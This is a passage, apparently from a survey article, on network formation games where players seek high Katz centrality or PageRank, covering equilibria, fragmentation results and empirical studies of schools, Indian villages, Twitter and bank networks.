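A player divides effort between two others only if a unit of effort earns the same with either. A more valuable player must therefore invest less in return, or the others would put all their effort into that player. Player 1 earns 0.3 for each unit of effort, whether it goes to player 2 (1 × 0.3) or player 3 (0.8 × 0.375). In the receive form with α = 1/2, the Katz scores are 0.72, 1.05 and 1.22, the reverse order of the players' values.

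This equilibrium is unstable under best-response dynamics. If player 2 gave player 1 slightly more than 0.3, player 1's best response would be to spend everything on player 2. Salonen notes the same instability in games where the reward for an extra hour rises as both friends invest more. In the Katz game, by contrast, best-response dynamics lead to an equilibrium.

If returns diminish fast enough, the ranking reverses. At an equilibrium where everyone invests in everyone and keeps some effort for private use, the centrality scores then rank the players in the same order as the common valuation. In one of Salonen's examples, the benefit to i is j's value times the fourth root of i's investment and the square root of j's. If j is twice as valuable as i, then i invests 1.74 times as much in their link as j does. The more valuable players receive more effort and have higher scores.

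The same Katz centrality ranking can therefore imply opposite things about whom people value, depending on returns that an observer of the network cannot see. In the Katz game with unrestricted links, an observer can tell from the ranking who has the largest budget.

Salonen's equilibria also differ in shape from those of the Katz game, and indirect connections explain much of the difference. Salonen finds that the best networks for the players are often complete. In an earlier budget game by Bloch and Dutta, where indirect connections count and one side can create a link alone, the best networks are stars. The Katz game shares both features, and it also produces a star when one agent has the largest budget and all links are open.

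## What changes when the payoff is PageRank, a share of a fixed total?

In the budget game, an agent's score counts the walks that leave the agent, so every link it makes adds to its score directly. PageRank and the receive form of Katz centrality count the walks that arrive. An agent cannot make others link to it, so its own links raise such a score only if the walks that leave along those links come back to it.

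### Links that lead back

The receive-form score of a member i splits into a part that i's links affect and a part that they don't. As in the budget game, let q_j be the total weight of the walks from j that stop at their first arrival at i, with q_i = 1 for the walk of length zero. After its first arrival, a walk may end, or it may leave i and return any number of times. Let r be the total weight of the walks that leave i and stop at their first return:

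r = sum over j of α A_ij q_j

The returns multiply the weight of the first arrivals by 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), so

b_i = (sum over all j of q_j) / (1 − r)

and c_i is one less than this. The numerator does not depend on i's links, because each of its walks stops before it could use one. The links matter only through r, so a member with a limited number of links should choose the members with the highest q, which are the ones most likely to lead back to it. How popular those members are is irrelevant.

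PageRank has the same form, except that each of i's links has weight β/d_i:

p_i = (1 − β)/n × (sum over all j of q_j) / (1 − β × the average q of the members i links to)

Here q_j is the probability that the random surfer, starting at j, reaches i before its next random jump. Sheldon (2010) derives this version in *Manipulation of PageRank and Collective Hidden Markov Models*. Because the denominator contains an average, a link to someone with a below-average q lowers i's PageRank, even if the surfer can get back to i from that person.

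In Katz's group, Fay chooses Ann and Dora. With β = 0.85, q is 0.85 for Ann, who chooses only Fay, and 0.66 for Dora. If Fay drops Dora, the average q of her choices rises, and her PageRank goes from 0.322 to 0.414. Her Katz centrality with α = 1/2 would fall from 12.6 to 6.6, because Katz centrality does not divide a player's score among her links, so every link that leads back to her adds to r. A player who wants a high receive-form Katz score and can make any number of links for free therefore never gains by cutting one.

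The most profitable arrangement under PageRank is a pair of pages that link only to each other. The surfer then returns with probability β² = 0.72 before jumping, which makes a page's PageRank 3.6 times what it would be if no link led back. Sheldon puts the usual gain at three to four times. A measure of reputation should depend on what others think, so a page's ability to raise its own score through its links is a weakness. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) proposes ranking pages by how long the surfer takes to reach them for the first time. Sheldon shows that this ranking depends only on the sum in the numerator, so a page's own links cannot change its score. Someone can still gain by creating many fake pages, because the surfer's random jumps then often land on pages that link to the real one.

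### Any number of links

Hopcroft and Sheldon also introduced a game in which every player chooses any number of outgoing links and wants a high PageRank. By the formula above, a best response for i is to link only to players with the highest q. Those players already link to i. If j does not link to i, the surfer must move from j to another player first, so q_j is β times the average q of the players j links to. Unless q_j is 0, at least one of those players has a higher q than j, so i should link to that player instead.

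Players who receive links therefore link only to those who link to them. Sheldon shows that an equilibrium consists of separate groups in which every link runs both ways, plus single players who receive no links but may link into the groups. Within a group, all of a player's neighbours must be equally likely to lead back to it. A line of four fails this test. With β = 0.85, player 2 has q = 0.85 for player 1, who links to no one else, and 0.67 for player 3, who also links to player 4. Player 2 drops player 3, and the line splits into two pairs. Rings, stars and complete networks pass because each player's neighbours are interchangeable.

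Those three shapes are equilibria for every value of β. Sheldon proves that a connected network has this property exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Everybody has the same number of links, or the players form two sets, with links only between the sets and the same number of links for everybody within a set.
- For every length, the number of walks of that length between two linked players is the same for all linked pairs.

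Real networks rarely have this much symmetry. Hopcroft and Sheldon asked whether every equilibrium has it, and *On the α-Sensitivity of Nash Equilibria in PageRank-Based Network Reputation Games* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2009) showed that some do not. Its counterexamples consist of several complete groups and some connectors, each linked to one member of every group. With four groups of six and six connectors, a group member is linked to five fellow members, which have six links each, and to one connector, which has four. If jumps are frequent, only the next step matters, and the connector is more likely to send the surfer straight back because it has fewer links. If jumps are rare, fellow members are better to link to, because the connector often sends the surfer to another group. The two are equally good when β is about 0.52, and the network is an equilibrium only at that value. At 0.85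 the members would drop their links to connectors, and at 0.3 they would drop their links to each other.

Players are unlikely to reach such elaborate equilibria. Sheldon simulated best-response dynamics starting from 11,402 British web hosts and their 730,774 links, as recorded in 2006. The players took turns in random order, and each linked to everybody tied for the highest q, which keeps as many links as possible. Seven of the ten runs stopped after three rounds. Every run produced about 3,600 separate pairs, about 1,200 single hosts, and some small stars, lines and rings. The largest group in any run was a star of 109 hosts. The average number of links per host fell from 64 to 3.3 in the first round, and the large connected core of the network disappeared.

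The cuts alone do not explain this, because when Sheldon had each host replace its links with one random link, which removes even more links, much of the connected structure survived until hosts averaged close to one link each. But the starting data are also evidence against the model as a description of the web. Eight years after Brin and Page published PageRank, most of these hosts still belonged to one connected core, so the people running them were not choosing links only to raise their PageRank.

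*Reputation Games for Undirected Graphs* (2012) adapts the game to social networks, where players can delete links at will but usually need the other player's permission to add one.

### A fixed number of links

In Hopcroft and Sheldon's game, much of the fragmentation comes from players deleting links. Catalano, Castaldo and colleagues (2025) remove this option in *On a Network Centrality Maximization Game* by requiring each player i to place a fixed number of links, d_i, each on a different player. The payoff is still PageRank.

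The PageRank game resembles the budget game. Each player in effect has a budget of β, which it must divide equally among its d_i links, and its payoff is the receive form of Katz centrality multiplied by (1 − β)/n. The multiplier does not affect anyone's choices, so the main difference from the game of Balaji R and colleagues is that the score counts walks in the opposite direction.

In many games with a fixed total, players' improving moves can cycle for ever. Catalano and colleagues show that the PageRank game has a potential function, a quantity that rises with every improving move, whoever makes it. Because there are finitely many networks, this quantity cannot rise for ever, so improving moves must end at a Nash equilibrium.

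The proof counts trees. A tree rooted at player i gives every other player one step to somebody, such that following the steps always leads to i. With three players there are three trees rooted at player 1: 2 and 3 both step to 1, or 2 steps to 3 and 3 to 1, or 3 steps to 2 and 2 to 1. The weight of a tree is the product of the surfer's probabilities of taking its steps, whether by a link or by a jump. Let N_i be the total weight of the trees rooted at i, and Z the sum of N_i over all players. The Markov chain tree theorem, a standard result about random processes, states that

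p_i = N_i / Z

A tree rooted at i contains no step from i, so i's links have no effect on N_i. So when i changes its links, its PageRank rises exactly when Z falls. This is true for every player, which makes −log Z a potential function.

Suppose that three players have one link each and start in a one-way ring, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. With β = 0.85, the surfer follows a player's link with probability 0.9, including jumps that happen to land there, and goes to each other player with probability 0.05. (A jump may also leave the surfer where it is.) Player 1 then switches its link from 2 to 3:

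| | N_1 | N_2 | N_3 | Z | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 0.8575 | 0.8575 | 0.8575 | 2.5725 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Player 1 links to 3 | 0.8575 | 0.0925 | 0.9 | 1.85 | 0.464 | 0.05 | 0.486 |

Player 1 gains because Z falls while N_1 stays the same. Player 3 gains even more, although it did nothing. Both gains come out of player 2's share. In the budget game, by contrast, an improving move never lowers anybody's score.

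The potential does not depend on the fixed total. In the receive form of Katz centrality, 1 − r equals the determinant of I − αA divided by the determinant of the same matrix with player i's row and column removed. Only the first determinant depends on i's links, so every move that improves i's payoff lowers it.

### Why best responses stay close to home

Catalano and colleagues describe the same payoff in terms of time. A page's PageRank is 1 divided by the average number of steps the surfer takes to return to it. In the example, the surfer takes an average of 1.17 steps to reach player 1 from player 3 and 2.16 steps from player 2. Player 1's average return time is therefore 2.16 steps if it links to 3 and 3 steps if it links to 2, which gives the PageRanks of 0.464 and 0.333 in the table. In general, player i should link to the d_i players from whom the surfer reaches it in the fewest steps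 on average.

These are also the players with the highest q. Let T be the average time to reach i after a random jump. From j, the surfer reaches i in an average of

(1 − q_j) × (1/(1 − β) + T)

steps, so a higher q always means a shorter time. It follows that the best choice does not depend on where the surfer's jumps land, since q describes only what happens before the next jump. A player should make the same links whether the surfer jumps to everybody equally often or mostly to a few famous pages.

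The best choices also lie within d_i steps of i. Suppose that i's best response includes j. Either j links to i, or one of j's choices has a higher q than j. That player must then be among i's choices too, since i takes the players with the highest q. The same argument applies to that player, and then to the next, and q rises at every step, so the chain never repeats and must end at i. All its members are among i's d_i choices, so it has at most d_i steps. (The argument requires that at least d_i other players can reach i. If fewer can, i links to all of them and places its remaining links anywhere.)

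With one link, a player links back to somebody who links to it. With two links, it chooses two such players, or one such player and somebody who links to that player. Players never need to consider anyone else, however large the network.

### Which networks are stable

A group here is a set of players who can all reach one another by following links. Catalano and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, each group either sends no links to the outside or receives none from it. If every player sends d links, a group that sends none outside needs at least d + 1 members, because each member links to d others in the group.

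With one link each, the closed groups are pairs. Any players outside the pairs receive no links, so they all link to players in pairs, and they would gain nothing by linking elsewhere. Many players can be left out in a Nash equilibrium. But if players choose at random between equally good options, one left-out player eventually links to another, who links back, and they become a pair. Best-response dynamics therefore end with everybody in pairs, or with one player left over if the number of players is odd. Which player is left over can change. In the three-player example, players 1 and 2 both link to player 3, who can link back to either. If player 3 switches from player 1 to player 2, player 1 is left out.

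For two links each, Catalano and colleagues give a complete list of the networks in which best-response dynamics can end:

- separate rings of any size from three upwards, with links in both directions;
- separate triangles and one butterfly;
- separate triangles and one pair, whose members link to each other and each send their other link to a member of some triangle.

A butterfly has a centre and two wings of two players each. Each wing player links to its partner and to the centre, and the centre links to one player in each wing. All four wing players are equally likely to lead back to the centre, so the centre does equally well linking to any two of them. If it links to both members of one wing, it forms a triangle with them, and the other wing becomes the pair in the last case. Only the rings are strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by changing its links.

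The two-link result completes earlier work by the same four researchers. Their conference paper *On a Centrality Maximization Game* (Castaldo, Catalano and colleagues, 2020) gave a full classification for one link but only a "fairly complete" one for two. The paper calls the payoff Bonacich centrality, although the formula is that of PageRank.

A ring of 100 players and 25 rings of four are both equilibria, so the incentives do not always break a network apart. Fragmentation becomes more likely if players sometimes make mistakes, choosing among their options at random but favouring those that give them a higher PageRank. As mistakes become rare, the process spends almost all its time in the networks with the lowest Z. When β is close to 1, these are the networks with the most closed groups. Every tree must lead out of each closed group that does not contain its root, and the only way out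 is a jump, which has a probability proportional to 1 − β. Each additional closed group therefore multiplies Z by about 1 − β. If the number of players is a multiple of d + 1, the players end up in complete groups of d + 1 with no links between them.

Making more links doesn't help a player receive them. Catalano and colleagues consider a case where one player must link to everybody else and the others have only a few links each. With 16 players, 15 of whom have two links, the network with the lowest Z for β near 1 consists of five triangles and a hub that links to all 15 players and receives no links.

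The closed groups also bring no collective benefit. If four players with one link each start in a one-way ring, each has a PageRank of 1/4. Player 1 can gain by switching its link from player 2 to player 4, who already links to it. Player 3 can then gain in the same way by switching its link from player 4 to player 2. The result is two pairs, and each player has 1/4 again.

### How often the network falls apart

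Catalano and colleagues also simulated best-response dynamics for 100 to 250 players with three to nine links each, at values of β from 0.1 to 0.9. They started from 50 random networks for each combination and stopped after 100,000 turns. They measured fragmentation by dividing the number of groups by n/(d + 1), so a value near 1 means that the network is about as fragmented as possible.

With four links each, the measure was above 0.6 at every β. With seven links each, the networks stayed mostly connected when β was below about 0.66 and broke into almost as many groups as possible above it. Google's original value of 0.85 is well above this threshold, which Catalano and colleagues have not proved. The connected networks at low β show how much their conclusion about fragmentation depends on the parameters.

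In further simulations, many players had few links and a few had many. The final network was more connected when the hubs were larger. But even with the moderately uneven distributions typical in the study of networks, the players ended up in many separate groups, and β made little difference. When hardly anybody had more than one link, most groups were pairs.

Other games in which players have a limited number of links lead to different networks. Catalano and colleagues point out that equilibria are connected in a closely related model where players want short distances to everybody else. Those players have a reason to link to strangers, unlike players who want a high PageRank.

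### Passing the buck

The same mathematics describes players with the opposite aim. In *The Buck-Passing Game* (Cominetti, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2018), each player chooses one neighbour to take over responsibility for a job, and wants it to come back as rarely as possible. The job eventually circulates around a loop of k players, each of whom holds it 1/k of the time, and it never returns to anyone outside the loop.

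Players on the loop therefore want to lengthen it or leave it. A one-way ring through all the players is an equilibrium, because nobody can do either. Cominetti and colleagues then reverse the game so that players compete to hold the buck. Players now shorten their loops, so a network of separate pairs is an equilibrium. Both games have the same potential function, but players' moves raise it in one game and lower it in the other.

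Cominetti and colleagues treat the PageRank game as a special case of buck-holding, in which random jumps sometimes move the buck and each page may link to several others. Their theorem guarantees an equilibrium even if rules restrict which sets of links a page may choose. Catalano and colleagues cite this result, Hopcroft and Sheldon's game and the paper by Chen and colleagues as the closest predecessors of their own work. They say that the existence proof does not show what the equilibria look like, and that none of Hopcroft and Sheldon's results carries over to a fixed number of links.

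### Choosing whom to listen to

PageRank also measures influence in a model of opinions, which gives players a reason to want it other than a high place in search results. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person starts with an opinion, a number a_i, and keeps some attachment to it. In every round, a person's new opinion is β times the average opinion of the people they listen to, plus (1 − β) times their own starting opinion. Catalano and colleagues show that the group's average opinion in the long run is

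p_1 a_1 + p_2 a_2 + … + p_n a_n

where a link from i to j means that i listens to j. A person's PageRank is therefore the weight of their starting opinion in the final average.

Suppose that person 1 in the three-player example starts with an opinion of 1 and the other two with 0. In the one-way ring, the average opinion settles at 0.333. If person 1 switches to listening to person 3, who listens to person 1, it settles at 0.464. The average rises even though nobody new listens to person 1, because person 1 now hears more of their own opinion back. This raises their final opinion from 0.39 to 0.54, which also raises the opinions of those who listen to them directly or indirectly.

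This supports PageRank as a payoff in the way that the effort game supports Katz centrality, because the score follows from how people respond to one another. But the justification assumes that people choose whom to listen to with the aim of winning the argument. People who also want to learn would have a reason to listen to those who disagree with them, and the payoff doesn't reward that.

### Hierarchies or closed groups

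The budget game and the PageRank game have different outcomes mainly because their scores count walks in different directions. In the broadcast form, a link to j gives i a share of j's score whether or not j links back, so everybody wants to link to the highest-scoring member they can reach. In the receive form, a link helps i only through walks that return to i, so everybody wants to link to members who already lead to them.

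The three agents with budgets of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 show the difference. Suppose that agent 1 spends everything on itself, agent 3 spends everything on agent 2, and agent 2 has to choose between them:

| Agent 2 links to | Broadcast score | Receive score |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1, who ignores it | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| agent 3, who links to it | 0.52 | 0.30 |

In the broadcast form, agent 2 links upwards to agent 1, and a hierarchy forms. In the receive form, agent 2 links to agent 3 despite agent 3's smaller budget, and the two pair up.

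The receive form also makes it harder for good partners to pair up. Without self-links, the broadcast game has only one equilibrium, in which agents 1 and 2 link to each other and agent 3 links to agent 1. This is also an equilibrium in the receive form, where it gives agent 1 a score of 1. But the receive form has another equilibrium, in which agents 1 and 3 link to each other and agent 2 links to agent 3. Agent 1 then scores only 0.42, and agent 2 scores 0. Agents 1 and 2 would both score higher if they linked to each other, but neither can gain by changing its links alone. Agent 2 gains nothing by linking to agent 1 unless agent 1 links back, and agent 1 loses if it links to agent 2 while agent 2 does not link back.

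If links are free and unlimited and each carries its full weight, a player gains from every link that leads back to them, and the complete network is an equilibrium under both forms of Katz centrality. Players must choose among links when they have a budget or a fixed number of links, or when PageRank divides their vote, and the direction of the score then determines whom they link to.

The fixed total affects who gains from the network more than it affects the network's shape. Agents in the budget game make the same choices whether they want a high score or a large share of the total, and the pairs in the receive form appear even though its total can vary. But with a fixed total, no change to the network can raise the players' combined payoff.

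## What evidence is there that such scores track influence and that people seek them?

Whether a score measures influence is a separate question from whether people try to raise it. Evidence on whether it measures influence comes from school friendships, Indian villages and Twitter. There is less evidence on whether people try to raise it, and most of that comes from the shape of networks among banks and countries.

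### Grades and friendships

*Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education* (Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou, 2009) fitted a version of the effort game to a survey of US pupils in grades 7 to 12, who named up to five male and five female best friends in 1994–95. The main analysis covers 11,491 pupils in 181 separate friendship networks and measures school performance with an index of grades in several subjects. A rise of one standard deviation in Katz-Bonacich centrality is associated with a rise in school performance of about 7% of a standard deviation, compared with about 17% for parental education.

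The study controls for each pupil's own characteristics, their friends' characteristics, and whatever everybody in the same network has in common. It then estimates how the unexplained part of a pupil's grades depends on their number of friends and on the unexplained part of those friends' grades. The second effect, α, is positive if friends get similar grades for reasons that the controls miss.

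This pattern could arise because friends help each other or because diligent pupils choose diligent friends. Controls for motivation, self-esteem and parental care rule out part of the second explanation. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues also found no significant correlation between pupils' characteristics and the averages in their networks, but this tests only whether similar pupils end up in the same network, not whether they befriend each other within it.

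The estimate of α, 0.57, is hard to interpret. In slides from February 2009, the team records each friendship as 0 or 1, and the smallest network has 16 members. The largest eigenvalue of a connected network of that size or larger is at least 1.97 or so, the value for a line of 16 people. The score is finite only if α is below the reciprocal of that eigenvalue, which is at most about 0.51, so at 0.57 the score would be infinite in every network. The team presumably rescaled the links, in which case 0.57 is not the fraction of influence passed on through each friendship.

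The slides also give the scores a standard deviation of 2.79, although they range only from 0.32 to 3.48. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, which is 1.58 here. If the 7% is based on 2.79, the correct effect is at most about 4%.

In a later study of the same survey, Houndetoungan, Kouame and Vlassopoulos (2024) treat effort as unobserved instead of using grades as a stand-in for it. The usual method gives peer effects 40% lower than theirs. Their result supports the idea that pupils affect each other, but it also shows how much the estimate of α depends on the statistical model.

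Liu, Patacchini and colleagues (2010), in *Criminal Networks*, used the survey to look for key players in delinquency, the people whose removal would reduce crime the most. They found that key players are not necessarily the most active offenders. They calculated the effects of removal from the model, so the result cannot show that crime would fall by the predicted amount.

### News in Indian villages

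How far news of a new product travels depends partly on who hears it first. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2013), in *The Diffusion of Microfinance*, used this to test centrality scores in 43 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. Six months before a lender arrived, they surveyed who visited, advised, prayed with and lent to whom. The lender then told village leaders, such as teachers and shopkeepers, about its loans and asked them to spread the word. It chose leaders by the same rule in every village, without knowing the networks, so the leaders' centrality varied from village to village for reasons that probably had little to do with the demand for loans.

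More households took loans where the leaders had higher diffusion centrality, the Katz sum cut off after a fixed number of links. Participation was 10.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of leaders' centrality than at the 10th. In a regression that included seven scores together, the estimate for diffusion centrality was twice its standard error. The estimates for degree and Katz-Bonacich centrality were negative and not significant.

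That is weaker evidence against the infinite sum than it seems, because diffusion and Katz-Bonacich centrality add up the same walks with different weights, and 43 villages are a small sample for telling seven related scores apart. The abstract of an earlier working paper on the same villages singled out eigenvector centrality instead. The data favour scores that count indirect links as well as direct ones, but they don't establish how much weight long walks should get.

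Informed households that joined were seven times as likely to pass the news on as those that did not join. But an informed household was no more likely to join if the neighbours who told it had joined themselves. So in these villages the score predicted how far information spread, and the study found no sign that neighbours' choices influenced whether a household joined.

Banerjee and colleagues later asked adults in 33 villages whom they would tell if they wanted news of an event, or of a loan, to reach everyone. About half of the households answered, and they largely agreed. Only 4% of households received a nomination for the event, and the median nominee received nine nominations. A household whose diffusion centrality was one standard deviation higher received about 80% more nominations.

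Once the team accounted for diffusion centrality, a household's number of links no longer predicted nominations. This is the best evidence in these studies that walks matter separately from links. Diffusion centrality was harder to separate from eigenvector centrality, and including the latter cut the estimate for diffusion centrality by about half. A method for selecting the most useful predictors kept only diffusion centrality for the event. For the loan, it also kept the number of links, whose effect was not significant.

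The team then ran an experiment in 213 other villages. They told three or five households in each about a free phone call that would win the caller cash or a mobile phone, and counted the calls:

| Who heard first | Average number of calls |
|---|---|
| Random households | 8.1 |
| Village elders | 6.9 |
| People whom villagers had nominated | 11.7 |

Choosing nominees instead of random households added 3.65 calls after adjustment, but this gain could be chance (p = 0.19). Some random households were also nominees, so comparing villages by whether at least one nominee heard first gives a clearer result. In that comparison, reaching a nominee added 3.79 calls (p = 0.04).

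A larger trial in 521 villages in Haryana used reminders about vaccination. Banerjee and colleagues report that where random households spread the word, an average of 18.11 children attended each monthly camp and received a vaccine, compared with 23 where nominees spread it.

Because these trials randomized nominations rather than centrality, they show that villagers can identify good messengers but don't show that a walk count would find the same people. To check this, the team mapped the networks of most of the random villages in the phone experiment. Calls rose by 5.18 if one of the first households had high diffusion centrality, and by 6.65 if one was a nominee. Accounting for centrality reduced the estimate for nominees only slightly, possibly because nominees are also more talkative or more trusted than other central people, or because the surveys missed some links.

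### Experts' opinions on Twitter

In *Discovering and validating influence in a dynamic online social network*, Laflin, Mantzaris and colleagues (2013) ranked accounts that tweeted about travel and holidays. Their preferred scores count a walk only if its messages were sent in the order of the walk. If Ben wrote to Carl on Monday and Ann wrote to Ben on Tuesday, Ann cannot have prompted Ben's message, so the walk from Ann through Ben to Carl does not count.

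Five social media professionals, who could read the tweets, judged the same accounts. Laflin and colleagues report that the top ten accounts by time-ordered score were sometimes hard to distinguish from an expert's top ten. The time-ordered scores were also less likely than other scores to favour accounts that seemed to send out web links automatically. Sending many messages does little to raise an account's time-ordered walk count unless others respond by sending messages of their own.

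The benchmark here is the experts' judgment of influence. That judgment may be correct, but the comparison does not measure whether a tweet changed anyone's travel plans.

### Telling walks from links

In all of these studies, a member with many links usually has many walks too. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues state that their model can separate the two exactly when at least two pupils differ in the average number of friends their friends have. A ring does not meet this condition, and neither does the bargaining network on which Bonacich's score failed, because in both, everybody's neighbours have two links on average.

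No network in the school data fails the test, but passing shows only that the data contain some information about walks. The amount may be small, as it was in Benzi and Klymko's networks at low α.

None of these researchers observed α directly. The school study estimated it from the similarity of friends' grades. The microfinance study estimated how often households pass on news, but set α to 1/λ when computing diffusion centrality. Its results held when α and the number of periods changed by up to 25%, so they are less likely to be due to a lucky choice of parameters, but this does not show how quickly influence fades.

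### Do real networks look as if people sought centrality?

König and colleagues predict nested networks when agents form links to raise their Katz centrality and links decay. They compared this prediction with four real networks. Matrix temperature measures how far a network departs from perfect nesting, so a lower temperature means more nesting, although comparisons between networks of different size and density are rough. The noise estimate measures how randomly agents choose partners, and only its relative size is meaningful.

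| Network | Members | Matrix temperature | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian banks, 2008 | 770 | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| International banking, 2011 | 239 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| Trade between countries, 2000 | 196 | 7.26 | 20.5 |
| Arms trade, 1950–2010 | 246 | 1.72 | 24.9 |

All four networks were far more nested than randomly generated comparison networks. Simulations of the model also roughly reproduced how many links members have, how many their partners have, and how often those partners link to each other. The model fit the banks best. The networks don't need to be perfectly nested to support the model. In a perfectly nested network, the average distance between connected members is below 2, while in three of these networks it is about 2.25. In the model, noise accounts for this difference.

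However, the fit gives little evidence of what banks and countries want. To make the estimation feasible, König and colleagues assumed that α is small and replaced Katz-Bonacich centrality with the number of links. In the model they fitted, agents therefore look for partners with many links, and in a nested network these are also the most central ones.

Motives other than seeking a high score can also produce nested networks. König and colleagues suggest that small banks deal with large ones for security and cheaper services, and large banks accept because they can charge more. Neither needs to care about chains of banks further away. *Nestedness in complex networks* (2019), a review, covers several mechanisms and traces the idea of nestedness back more than 80 years to the study of where species live. Species that benefit each other also form nested networks, though they do not choose partners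 to raise a score.

The prediction fails for some networks of people. König and colleagues acknowledge that scientists' co-authorship networks tend not to be nested, because well-connected authors tend to work with each other. An extension of their model that limits the number of links can produce this tendency.

The other formation games fit ordinary social data no better. In the budget game, one well-chosen contact is always enough, but the US pupils declared 5.48 friends on average. The survey does not record how pupils divided their time, so they may still have spent most of it with one friend. The connected core of British web hosts in Sheldon's data is clearer evidence against the PageRank game.

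### What an experiment would need to separate

People can seek a high score only if they have some idea of who is central. Banerjee and colleagues prove that people could learn this by counting how often they hear news from each person. These counts eventually rank everybody by eigenvector centrality, provided that α is at least 1/λ. If news spreads more slowly, people may overrate those who are close to them.

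People may know who is central without wanting to be central themselves. Horvath's online experiment gave participants the payoffs of the effort game, so it tested how well they pursued a reward tied to centrality, not whether they would have wanted centrality without that reward. Their preference for the hardest workers does not show what attracted them either, because the hardest workers in this game are also the most central players and usually have the most links.

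A sharper test would offer a newcomer one free link, either to a member of a group of four who all know each other or to the centre of a four-person star. Both partners already have three links. Either choice puts one person at distance one from the newcomer and three at distance two, and the newcomer is in no triangle. With α = 0.25, however, the newcomer's Katz centrality would be 1.22 in the close-knit group and 0.67 in the star. People who want a high Katz score should choose the group, while people who want many links or short distances have no reason to prefer either. People who simply like close-knit groups would make the same choice, so the experiment would also have to vary how much participants earn from walks and check whether their choices change.
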